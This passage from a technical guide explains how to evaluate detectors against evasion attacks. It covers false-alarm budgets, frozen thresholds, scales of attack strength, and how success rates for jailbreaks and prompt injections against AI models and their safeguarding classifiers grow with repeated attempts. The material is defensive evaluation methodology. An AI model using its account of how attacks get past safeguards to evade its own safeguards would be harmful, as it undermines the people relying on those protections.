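| WildChat (real conversations with a chatbot), several turns | FPR at most 0.5 percentage points above that of the unguarded model |
| WildChat, single turn | FPR at most 5% |
| OR-Bench, a test for unnecessary refusals | FPR at most 5 percentage points above that of the unguarded model |

Two of the three limits cap the increase in refusals over the unguarded model, because that model already refuses some harmless requests. All three apply to the whole system, which is the right level for a budget because users don't care which classifier blocked their request.

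Anthropic then measured the effect on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from its Claude.ai service. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Some of those conversations may have deserved a refusal, so the figure is an upper estimate of the added false alarms, and it is far below the 5% allowed on single-turn WildChat. Anthropic used the limits on public data to choose the thresholds, but needed the measurement on real traffic to learn what users would experience.

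An earlier prototype held up well against people paid to break it, but it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, a rate Sharma and colleagues call impractical. Its resistance to attack is therefore weak evidence of what a usable system could achieve.

This method selects the pair of thresholds that happens to work best on the jailbreaks in the selection set, so recall on those same jailbreaks will tend to be a little too high. An evaluator who needs attacks to choose between thresholds should measure recall on different attacks.

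In the follow-up study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used a stricter budget. Before inviting people to attack two of their systems, they set the thresholds so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On production traffic, the older system refused 0.073% and the newer one 0.038%. The public data overestimated refusals for both, which is the safer direction for an error, but the older system refused nearly twice as often as the newer one despite having the same nominal budget. A later system refused 0.05% of traffic in a month-long trial that ended on 1 January 2026.

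### When the benign data are too easy

In the jailbreak-detector study, Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether a threshold set on one kind of benign data keeps its FPR on another. They used four detectors that look for signs of an attack inside a language model's computations and, for comparison, the simple text filter. They ran all five with each of four language models, for 20 combinations. For each combination, they set a threshold at a 5% budget using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the FPR on ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of prompts from real users.

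MTK's FPR stayed close to 5% on Dolly prompts that weren't used to set the threshold, but ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% on ToxicChat, depending on the language model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded the budget. Real users' prompts tend to score higher than Dolly's tidy instructions, so many harmless ones exceed a threshold set just above most Dolly scores.

With only 200 prompts, a threshold meant for 5% could plausibly give an FPR of up to about 9% by chance, but most combinations were above that, so chance doesn't explain the result. For MTK, thresholds from equally small samples of ToxicChat gave a lower FPR than the Dolly threshold did. Removing WildChat prompts that contained obvious signs of a jailbreak didn't lower the FPR much. Thresholds set on either of the two real-user collections came closer to the intended FPR on the other, though they didn't match it exactly.

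A threshold that is too low also raises recall, which makes the detector look better than it is. The table shows this for Llama-2. FPR is the share of ToxicChat prompts flagged, and recall is averaged over the twelve jailbreak families.

| Detector | FPR, Dolly threshold | Recall, Dolly threshold | FPR, ToxicChat threshold | Recall, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
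| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 4.4% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| Text filter | 16.2% | 34.3% | 6.0% | 25.2% |

With the Dolly thresholds, MTK's recall is 19 percentage points higher than GradSafe's, but it flags three times as many harmless prompts. When both have an FPR near 5%, GradSafe's recall is higher by almost 13 points. All five thresholds in the Dolly columns had the same nominal budget, so a reader who saw only "recall at 5% FPR" would have picked the wrong detector.

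Small differences in FPR can decide a comparison. For one family of jailbreaks on Llama-2, MTK's recall rose from 11.4% to 100% as the FPR went from 5.4% to 7.6%, a difference of 11 false alarms on 500 benign prompts. The jailbreaks in this family all had similar scores, so a small change in the threshold was enough to detect almost all of them. An evaluator who finds such a jump should show recall at several FPRs around the budget, because the value at the budget itself is close to arbitrary.

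Tehabsim and colleagues compared curated and real-user thresholds only at the 5% budget. For a 1% budget, they set thresholds only on real-user prompts. The measured FPRs ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%, so some detectors still raised up to twice as many false alarms as intended. None of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of jailbreaks on average with any language model, even though their average AUCs reached 0.962. A Dolly threshold is untested at 1%, and there is little reason to be confident it would hold, because it would depend on the two or three highest-scoring of 200 prompts.

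The attacks were published jailbreaks that nobody had tuned against the detectors. This doesn't affect the false-alarm results, but the recall figures don't measure how well the detectors would do against an adaptive attack.

Even benign data from real users can understate the FPR for some of them. The Constitutional Classifiers for chemical weapons flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, they blocked 3.4% that the model would not have refused on its own, about nine times the rate of such extra refusals on ordinary traffic. An operator whose customers are mostly chemists would have to set the threshold on chemists' questions. One with mixed traffic should report the FPR for chemists separately, because the average can be low even when one group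 of users is refused often.

### Thresholds that depend on the attack

Some evaluators choose the threshold that gives the best F1 or accuracy on the test set, and choose it again after the attack. This can hide the attack's effect completely. Take the earlier example of four spam and five legitimate messages, and suppose the spammer's changes lower the spam scores from 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30 to 0.65, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15.

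| | Recall before | Recall after | FPR before | FPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold frozen at 0.75 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Threshold with the best F1 each time | 100% | 100% | 40% | 60% |

The filter catches none of the spam it used to catch if the threshold stays frozen. Re-tuning the threshold keeps recall at 100%, but the attack then causes more false alarms, which a plot of recall leaves out. Re-tuning also requires labels showing which messages are altered spam, and an operator would not have those when the attack begins.

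Tuning other parts of a detector on the test attacks causes a milder form of the same problem. In one experiment, Cunningham and colleagues combined the scores of two classifiers and picked the weights that let the fewest test attacks through. They kept refusals on WildChat at 0.1%, so the gain didn't come from extra false alarms. Equal weights did nearly as well for their best pair, so the effect there was probably small, but testing on a separate set of attacks would have shown whether it was.

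The same reasoning rules out a separate threshold for each kind of attack. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attack X at a threshold of 0.8, with an FPR of 0.1%, and 90% of attack Y at a threshold of 0.4, with an FPR of 6%. A table that lists 95% and 90% describes two different settings, but the operator has to choose one before knowing which attack will come. A threshold of 0.8 might catch only 20% of attack Y, while a threshold of 0.4 gives an FPR of 6% regardless of which attack comes, if any.

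An operator can run a separate detector for each kind of attack, each with its own threshold, but their false alarms add up. Ten detectors with an FPR of 0.1% each can together flag up to 1% of benign samples. In the plant with 2,880 decisions a day, that could raise the number of false alarms from about 3 a day to about 29. The evaluator therefore has to divide the budget among the detectors or measure the FPR of all ten together.

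The evaluator has to freeze any other part of the detector that can change, along with the threshold. MTK's scores, for example, depend on its collection of known benign and malicious prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues drew new collections from the same sources, kept the test prompts the same, and reset the threshold each time. On the language model Mistral, recall for one family of jailbreaks ranged from 0% to 100% across the draws. The evaluator should therefore also repeat the whole evaluation with several collections to measure how much the recall curve depends on the draw.

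## Choosing a scale of attack strength and its range

After freezing the threshold, the evaluator chooses a measure of attack strength for the horizontal axis of the recall curve, usually a limit on how far the attacker may change a single sample. Limits on attempts, queries and working time restrict the attacker in other ways. A useful scale gives higher values to changes that lose more function, cause more visible damage or take more effort. No scale does this perfectly, so the evaluator has to know where the chosen one ranks changes incorrectly.

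### Distances between lists of numbers

When a sample is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, the usual scales are distances between the original list and the altered one:

- L-infinity is the largest change to any single number.
- L1 is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance.

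An evaluator can also count how many numbers changed at all. The table compares two ways of altering a list of four numbers.

| Changes | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | Numbers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

The concentrated and spread-out alterations are the same size under L1. The concentrated one is larger under L-infinity and L2, but smaller by the number of features changed. L-infinity suits faint noise spread over a whole image, where any number of pixels can change as long as none changes much. It suits malware badly, because adding one item to a file can move a feature from 0 to 1. An L-infinity limit of 0.3 would forbid that easy change but allow small changes to all the other features, including many changes that no real edit could produce.

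Using any of the three distances assumes that a change of 0.1 means about the same for every feature. Packet sizes and time delays have no common unit, so evaluators usually rescale each feature first. The rescaling then determines how much the attacker may change each feature, so readers need to know it to interpret an L-infinity limit such as 0.05.

Even a well-defined limit leaves the attacker a lot of freedom. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) attacked ordinary image classifiers under an L1 limit. For small photographs made up of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, they set the limit at 4, which allows an attacker to move four numbers from one extreme to the other or to shift all 3,072 by about 0.0013.

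They then also capped the change to any single number. Across 18 combinations of attack, classifier and dataset, caps of at most 0.125 preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success, while the median size of the largest single change fell by 80%. Evaluators can therefore infer little from an L1 limit about what a successful alteration looks like, and those who use one should also report the largest single change.

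### Features, words, quality and control

Many samples are not naturally lists of numbers, and evaluators use other scales for them.

| Scale | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features changed | Every feature costs about the same to change | One real edit changes several features, or a feature can't change without breaking the program |
| Share of text edited | Every word matters about equally | A few words carry most of the meaning or most of the detector's evidence |
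| Loss of quality | The quality measure agrees with the people the attack must satisfy | The measure overlooks damage that people notice, or penalizes harmless changes |
| Share of a document that the attacker controls | Only the amount of her text matters | Its position and wording also matter |

Counting the features an attacker changes works best for yes-or-no features, such as whether an app asks for camera access. But the count depends on how the detector's designers chose the features, so ten changes against one detector may take more work than ten against another.

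*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) measures attack strength on text by an edit rate. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the original text into the altered one, divided by the length of the longer text. The edit rate doesn't measure how much the meaning changes, so deleting the word "not" counts the same as deleting "very".

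Quality scales try to measure the damage directly. Shirian and colleagues used two learned measures of the difference between images, LPIPS and DISTS, and some of their capped attacks had better (lower) scores on both. They caution that a lower score doesn't prove people would miss the change. Quality can also be the result instead of the budget, as in watermark tests that report the quality lost at a set recall.

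The share of a document that the attacker controls is easy to measure, but it leaves out what the attacker does with that share. Li and colleagues tested seven detectors of AI-written text after replacing about 20% of each text with human writing, so all the altered texts have the same strength on this scale. At an FPR of 5%, the recall of Binoculars, which compares how well two related language models predict a text, was 92.0% on unaltered text, 58.8% when the human passages were in random places and 65.3% when they replaced the ending. The recall of a simpler detector, which uses only the average log probability of the words, fell from 62.6% to 9.2% with random placement and 21.0% with replaced endings. The passages at the end were also chosen differently from the others, so position alone may not explain the gap.

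### Changing a feature vector and changing a real attack

Many detectors score a network connection or an app using only a list of features, called a feature vector, that a program computes from it. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of evasion attack on such detectors. A feature-space attack alters the feature vector directly, while a problem-space attack alters the real object, an Android app in this study, before the program computes its features.

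Feature-space attacks are far easier to run because the evaluator can treat the detector as a mathematical function and doesn't have to build working malware. However, it is difficult to turn a list of features back into a program. Many lists don't correspond to any possible program, and there is usually no formula for finding a program that has a given list of features.

*Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (Acharya and Zhang, 2026) describes each Windows program by 2,381 features and lets the attacker change every feature by up to a fixed amount. Some of the features are byte frequencies, which must add up to 100% for each file, so one cannot rise without another falling. The paper presents its results as a measure of how sensitive the classifier is, which is a reasonable use of such an attack, but they don't show how often a real program would get through.

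*Beyond Attack Success Rate*, by Espindola, Santin and colleagues, measures how large this gap can be. They trained a neural network to detect intrusions from summaries of network connections, called flows. It caught 4,788 (97%) of 4,937 unaltered flows from denial-of-service attacks. They then used two standard white-box algorithms, FGSM and PGD, to alter the flows' timing features, volume features or both.

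The researchers also checked whether each altered flow was internally consistent. For example, the mean packet length must lie between the shortest and the longest, and two fields that record total bytes must agree. All the original flows passed these checks. The table gives the results at the largest limit, an L-infinity distance of 0.1 on rescaled features, as shares of the 4,788 flows that the detector caught before they were altered.

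| Features altered | Algorithm | Evaded | Evaded and passed the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | FGSM | 2,942 (61.4%) | 2,884 (60.2%) |
| Timing | PGD | 2,872 (60.0%) | 1,254 (26.2%) |
| Volume | FGSM | 3,467 (72.4%) | 45 (0.9%) |
| Volume | PGD | 3,895 (81.3%) | 1 (0.02%) |
| Both | FGSM | 2,910 (60.8%) | 43 (0.9%) |
| Both | PGD | 3,871 (80.8%) | 6 (0.1%) |

PGD on volume features was the strongest attack by the usual measure, but all but one of its 3,895 successes had feature values that contradicted each other, so no real traffic could have produced them. FGSM on timing features was much weaker by that measure, yet nearly all of its successes passed the consistency checks.

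However, the last column may understate or overstate the true success rate. The algorithms did not enforce the checks, and an attacker who did might find many more consistent evasions. On the other hand, a flow that passes the checks may still be impossible to produce, or may no longer do any harm.

Espindola and colleagues also altered the packets themselves and recomputed the features. Every resulting flow passed the checks, as expected when all the features come from the same packets. They could not match the new flows to the old ones, so they reported no success rate for this attack. They also measured its strength on a different scale, so the two kinds of attack cannot be plotted on the same axis.

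A feature-space curve can still give a lower bound on recall against real attacks. Every change to a real object changes its features, so the best feature-space attacker can make any feature change that a problem-space attacker can make within the same limit. If recall stays high against the feature-space attacker, it will stay high against real attacks of that size. If recall collapses, the evaluator has learned little about real attacks and needs to test some.

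### Counting only attacks that still work

Problem-space attacks can fail too, because an alteration may destroy what made the sample dangerous. Suppose that a spammer alters 200 messages, changing up to 30 words in each, and that 40 of them no longer make sense:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Still sells the product (160) | 60 | 100 |
| No longer makes sense (40) | 5 | 35 |

The filter lets 135 of the 200 messages through, or 67.5%, but 35 of those are worthless to the spammer. Among the working messages, the evasion rate is 100 out of 160, or 62.5%. The joint success rate is the share of all attempts that both work and escape detection, which is 100 out of 200, or 50%. The last two are related:

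joint success rate = share of attempts that still work × evasion rate

*Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) proposed the joint success rate for detectors that protect an image classifier, where an attack works if the classifier mislabels the altered image. Earlier studies had scored the attack and the detector separately, so a detector got no credit when the attack failed by itself. The paper reports the joint success rate at the threshold where it equals the share of legitimate images that the detector rejects. This threshold changes with the attack, so it has the same problem as re-tuning for the best F1.

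Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) do use fixed false positive rates (FPRs) in *A Few Large Shifts*. They tested detectors of altered photographs against an attacker who knew both the classifier and the detector. The table gives joint success rates at a 5% FPR, calculated as one minus the published "robust accuracy". RLT is their own detector, and BEYOND is an earlier one.

| Detector | L-infinity limit 0.01 | L-infinity limit 0.031 |
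|---|---|---|
| RLT | 24.6% | 66.3% |
| BEYOND | 11.6% | 86.2% |

BEYOND is better at the smaller limit and RLT at the larger one, so their curves cross. A different attack raised joint success against RLT to between 77% and 79% at the limit of 0.031 by targeting its score directly.

When Yun and colleagues put RLT in front of a classifier trained on altered images, joint success under the same kind of attack fell to between 6.4% and 6.7%. Much of that improvement probably comes from the classifier being harder to fool. The joint success rate measures the whole system, so it can fall even if the detector doesn't catch a larger share of the attacks that fool the classifier.

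For a recall curve, the evaluator should compute recall only on attacks that still work, and report separately how many still work at each budget. Otherwise, if a large budget breaks most attacks, the detector can look robust or ineffective depending on whether it flags the broken ones.

### Severity relative to normal operation

A single absolute limit makes little sense in an industrial plant, where the readings include temperatures, pressures and flows. In the simulated chemical process that Blakely used, the limits on how fast readings could change varied by a factor of 5,201. He therefore defined severity relative to each reading's permitted range, which came mostly from data on normal operation.

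His software draws the disturbed values at random from this range. The four severity tiers differ in how far the values tend to lie from normal. The last column, calculated from Blakely's settings, gives the standard deviation for one reading in the simulator as a share of that reading's permitted range.

| Tier | Where the values tend to fall | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Where normal operation keeps the reading | 5% |
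| 2 | Farther out, but within the permitted range | 17% |
| 3 | Near the two ends of the range | 37% |
| 4 | Near the two ends of a wider range | 75% |

In the detector tests, Blakely moved any tier 4 value outside the permitted range back to the edge of that range, which made the tier milder than its definition suggests. Because the values are random, a tier 1 value can be more extreme than a tier 3 value. Disturbances also last longer at higher tiers. A tier therefore mixes sizes and durations and, unlike an attack budget, doesn't set a maximum.

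Blakely reported his main results at tier 2. He expected a simple limit alarm, which sounds when a sensor's reading leaves its permitted range, to handle many of the more severe disturbances. The alarm caught 67% of the readings from sensors stuck at false values at tier 3, and 83% at tier 4. But across eight kinds of disturbance, its median recall was zero through tier 3 and 11% at tier 4.

The next table gives recall at tier 2 and an FPR of 0.1% for the seven disturbances that he could run on both processes. Recall is the share of disturbed moments that the detector flags. "Classical" covers four established statistical methods, and "neural" covers two neural networks. Each figure is for the group's best method on that disturbance.

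| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial oscillation in a flow | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
| Setting changes that imitate an operator | 100% | 100% | 1% | 12% |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Related readings shifted together | 100% | 100% | 41% | 2% |
| Increasing sensor noise | 100% | 100% | 79% | 0% |
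| Replay of earlier readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The same tier gave very different results on the two processes. The neural networks caught most of three disturbances on the simulator but no more than 12% of any disturbance on the real plant. The best classical method did worse on the real plant for only one disturbance. An operator who relied on the simulator would have overestimated both groups, but would have overestimated the neural networks far more.

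The cause of the difference is unclear, because the two processes are also of different types, and the results might have differed just as much between two real plants. The classical figures are also somewhat optimistic, because they come from the best of four methods, chosen after the results were known. Nobody tuned the disturbances to evade the detectors, so an adaptive attacker could do better at any tier.

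### When a larger change is easier to miss or easier to catch

In Blakely's study, more severe disturbances were mostly easier to detect. On the plant, average AUC increased from tier 1 to tier 4 for nine of the 11 detectors and stayed flat for the other two. But greater severity did not help a detector based on how fast readings change to find sensors stuck at a false value. It scored them as less suspicious than healthy sensors, whose readings always fluctuate a little, and its AUC was about 0.44 at every tier. A method based on the level of the readings detected the stuck sensors almost perfectly.

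In AI-text detection, recall can even be higher on texts with larger edits. Li and colleagues used RAID, a public collection in which eleven kinds of attack alter the same AI-written texts. They grouped the altered texts by edit rate and measured recall at an FPR of 5%. They also reported recall separately for three of the attacks. The table shows four of the seven detectors, without the modification that Li and colleagues propose. Entropy gap and LRR are statistics based on how predictable each word is.

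| Detector | Edit rate up to 5% | 5–10% | 10–20% | Changed capitals | Alternative spelling | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 83% | 61% | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Entropy gap | 67% | 72% | 47% | 65% | 73% | 76% |
| LRR | 60% | 64% | 48% | 59% | 65% | 39% |
| Log likelihood | 49% | 56% | 30% | 45% | 59% | 28% |

All seven detectors caught a larger share of the texts with edit rates of 5–10% than of texts with lower rates. The extra edits may not have made any given text easier to detect, though. The three edit-rate groups contain different texts and different mixes of attacks, so the 5–10% group may contain more of the attacks that work badly.

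The last three columns are a fairer comparison, because each attack altered versions of the same 5,149 texts. Paraphrasing changes a text more thoroughly than altering some of its capital letters does. It was the stronger attack against log likelihood but the weaker one against Binoculars, so no scale based only on the text can put these two attacks in the right order for both detectors.

Measured detection rates can also rise with attack strength because the attack algorithm searches badly. When Espindola and colleagues let FGSM alter all the features, it evaded the detector less often once the limit rose above 0.05. Similarly, Shirian and colleagues found that a tighter cap on individual changes raised an attack's success against one image classifier from 63.5% to 67.3%. In both cases, the looser limit allowed everything that the tighter one did, so a thorough search would have succeeded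 at least as often under the looser limit.

Evaluators can remove this effect by counting a sample that evades detection at one budget as an evasion at every larger budget. A spam message that got past the filter with five changed words then counts as an evasion at ten, even if the ten-word attack failed on it. Grouping samples by how much they actually changed, as with the edit rates above, measures something different and can give a curve that goes up and down.

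### Where to start, where to stop and how to space the points

The attack-strength axis should start at zero. For problem-space attacks, it helps to run the samples through the whole procedure without deliberate changes, because unpacking and rebuilding an app can alter its features even if nobody edits the code. If recall changes at this point, the tools caused the change, and the evaluator should correct it before attributing any later drop to the attack.

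There are several sound reasons to stop:

- The altered samples no longer work. If only 3% of messages still make sense at 60 changed words, nothing beyond that point matters to a spammer.
- The change reaches a physical or functional limit. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L-infinity limit of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same plain grey, and no detector can then tell the originals apart.
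- Recall has levelled off, and a much larger budget leaves it where it was. The evaluator should first check that the attack really used the extra budget, because an algorithm that has got stuck produces the same flat line.

A strong attack can make a text's label doubtful. Li and colleagues tested replacement rates of up to 50%, at which point about half of each "machine-written" text was human writing. The operator decides whether a detector should flag such a text, and that decision sets the upper end of the scale.

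Li and colleagues also prove that a hard limit can exist. In their model, the attacker may replace each word with probability ε by any word she likes. Let r be the largest factor by which the AI model favours any word compared with the human writer who resembles it most. If

ε ≥ 1 − 1/r

then she can make the text statistically identical to that person's writing, and no detector can guarantee a recall above its FPR. With r = 1.5, replacing a third of the words is enough, and with r = 10 it takes 90%. The proof assumes that each word depends only on a fixed number of earlier words. Since nobody knows r for real writers, the formula is more useful for showing that the curve can reach the no-information line than for choosing an endpoint.

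Between the two ends, points are most useful where recall falls fastest. Suppose that a first sweep of a spam filter gives these results:

| Words changed | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 86% | 79% | 31% | 12% | 11% |

A straight line between the third and fourth points would put recall at 50% at about 16 words, but the true figure could be anywhere from just above 10 to just below 20. If two further tests give 74% at 12 words and 45% at 14, recall falls below 50% somewhere between those budgets. Testing more budgets above 40 words would add almost nothing. Adding points after seeing the first results is fair if the evaluator publishes all of them, because the threshold stays fixed.

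If the budget at which recall will fall is not even roughly known, the first sweep should multiply the budget at each step. Espindola and colleagues used 14 limits between 0.00001 and 0.1. Equal steps are simpler when the budget is a count. Bostani and colleagues, for example, trained their detectors with perturbation limits from 5 to 100 features in steps of 5. A logarithmic axis cannot show zero, so the clean recall needs its own mark at the left edge.

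Attack strength and the attacker's knowledge should be varied separately. Blakely's tiers combine the two by assumption. He assigns tier 1 to an attacker who knows only the normal range of the readings, tier 2 to one who also understands the physics of the plant, and tier 4 to one who knows nothing. A difference in recall between two tiers therefore doesn't measure how much the knowledge helps the attacker. A clearer design draws one curve for each level of knowledge, with the same budgets on all of them.

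Separate curves also help test the common assumption that the attacker with the most knowledge is the most dangerous, which Bostani and colleagues list among the mistakes they see in evaluations. They trained a neural network on malware altered by PK-Greedy, an attack with perfect knowledge of the detector, with a limit of 50 changed features. At the same limit, the network caught 63.6% of malware altered by PK-Greedy but only 0.3% of malware altered by EvadeDroid, which relies on the detector's outputs in response to queries. A curve for PK-Greedy alone would have made this detector look fairly robust.

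## Counting attempts, queries and effort as the attack budget

A spammer limited to changing ten words of a message can still send a hundred versions of it. An evaluator who limits the changes to each sample therefore also needs to limit the attacker's total effort, usually measured in attempts, queries, computation, money or working time.

An attempt is a real attack, sent in the hope that it gets through. A query is any sample submitted to the target, including those sent only to learn how it responds. The two counts differ most when the attacker has her own copy of the detector. A malware author who has bought a virus scanner can test 10,000 variants offline and release only the one that passes, which takes 10,000 queries but one attempt. Someone attacking an online AI service has to send everything through the provider, so her queries are usually attempts too, and too many may get her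 account closed.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that a detector has recall R on working attacks, so each attempt evades it with probability p = 1 − R. If the attempts are independent, the detector flags all k of them with probability R^k, and therefore

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k = 1 − R^k

| Recall per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
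|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | 7 |
| 99% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 693 |

When the evasion rate p is small, an attacker needs about 0.69/p attempts for an even chance of success, so cutting p to a tenth means she needs ten times as many attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to show that an attack with a 1% success rate reaches about 60% over 90 attempts without becoming any more effective.

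A campaign is all the attempts against one target. R^k is the share of campaigns in which the detector flags every attempt, and an evaluator can plot this campaign recall against k. "Campaign recall" could also mean the share of campaigns in which the detector flags at least one attempt, which is 1 − (1 − R)^k and rises with k. If recall per attempt is 90% and a campaign has ten attempts, the first figure is 35% and the second is almost 100%.

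The operator's response to an alarm determines which figure matters. If the operator only blocks the flagged item, the attacker can keep trying and the first figure applies. If the operator bans her at the m-th alarm, she has to succeed before her m-th failure, and her chance is 1 − R^m, where R is the recall, however many attempts she planned. With a recall of 90% and a ban at the third alarm, her chance is 27%. This assumes she can't open another account.

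### Testing the formula on prompt injection

AI developers now publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts in system cards, which describe the tests of a new model. Anthropic's system card for the language model Claude Opus 4.5 includes a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Gray Swan took attacks that expert testers had refined in a public competition, kept those that worked against several models, and measured success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The second column below lists the results reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

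| Attempts | Reported success | Formula with p = 4.7% | Two groups of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The formula is nearly right at ten attempts and far too high at 100. The most likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Attacks on the easy targets succeed early, after which further attempts on them add nothing, while the hard targets continue to resist. The last column assumes that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success against 63% of targets and no chance against the other 37%. Under this assumption, the formula holds within each group but not for the average across all targets. Both numbers were chosen to match the first and last rows, so only the middle row tests them, and the error there is less than half a percentage point.

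If targets differ in difficulty, the average success rate over k independent attempts is always lower than the formula gives for the average p, because (1 − p)^k is convex in p. Similar attempts, which tend to fail together, would also lower the success rate, and three figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

They also don't show what would happen at 1,000 attempts. If each attempt on the hard 37% of targets had a 1 in 2,000 chance of succeeding, the overall success rate at 100 attempts would be less than two points higher than if those attempts always failed, but at 1,000 it would be nearly 15 points higher.

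Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 allows a more direct test because it reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts per scenario. In the coding tests, the model worked on software, and in the computer-use test, it operated a computer through its screen. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it acts. None of these runs used extra safeguards.

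| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 5, thinking | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5, no thinking | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| Coding, Mythos 5, thinking | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 4.8, thinking | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 5, thinking | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

The formula overestimates the damage in every row. In the computer-use test, the 0.54% average is about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. About 7.5% of the 200 attempts on that scenario succeeded, while all 200 failed on each of the other 13, so the average doesn't match the success rate of any scenario.

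An attacker who learns from her failures could succeed more often than the formula predicts, because p would rise from one attempt to the next. In the Opus 4.5 coding test, Shade could refine its attack over 200 attempts. Against the model with thinking, its success rate was 0.3% after one attempt and 10.0% after 200, while the formula gives 45%. Any improvement from refining the attack was too small to make up for the difficulty of the hard scenarios.

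An evaluator with 200 attempts on each target can estimate success at any smaller k without the independence formula. If c of n attempts on a target succeeded, the chance that k of them, picked at random, include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the vulnerable computer-use scenario, with 15 successes in 200, this comes to 55% at ten attempts. Averaged with thirteen zeros, it gives 3.9% for the whole test. This works only when the order of the attempts doesn't matter. For an attacker who learns, the evaluator should record which attempt succeeded first on each target and plot the share of targets still standing after each attempt.

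### Success against a whole system

The Opus 5 card also compares models from several developers on a fixed set of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Gray Swan built this benchmark with Anthropic, other developers and two government institutes.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
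| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

Attackers succeeded 3.1% of the time with a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% of the time with 15 attempts against Opus 5. Without the number of attempts, these rates would make the two models look almost equally robust.

The rates aren't quite comparable across models, because Anthropic's ran without extra safeguards while the others ran on their public services, which may have included some. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so none of the rates measures how often an attacker who adapts would succeed.

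Like the joint success rate, these figures measure a whole system rather than one classifier's recall. An injection that no classifier flags can still fail because the model ignores it or never reaches the harmful step. But comparing the rates from the same tests with and without a classifier gives a rough estimate of its recall on attacks that would otherwise have worked.

In the coding tests, Anthropic added probes, which inspect incoming material before the model acts on it. Success against Opus 5 with thinking fell from 0.56% to 0.18% of attempts, as if the probes had caught about 68% of the attacks that fooled the model. For Opus 4.8 without thinking, the figure is 76%. But for Mythos 5, success only fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, a 9% drop, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Adding a filter that only blocks attacks can't increase the number of broken scenarios, so the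 separate runs must have differed in other ways, perhaps only by chance. None of these estimates should be plotted on a recall curve without an FPR for the probes.

Safeguards can also change which model looks best. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser test scenarios when Anthropic's strongest safeguards were on. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for the smaller Sonnet 5.

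Attack success rates also depend on the task. VentureBeat reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test. When it operated a graphical interface with thinking on, 17.8% of single attempts and 78.6% of 200-attempt campaigns succeeded without safeguards. With safeguards, 57.1% of the campaigns succeeded. A success rate therefore needs to be reported with the task, the safeguards, the number of attempts, and whether it counts attempts or targets.

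### Giving every attack the same number of calls

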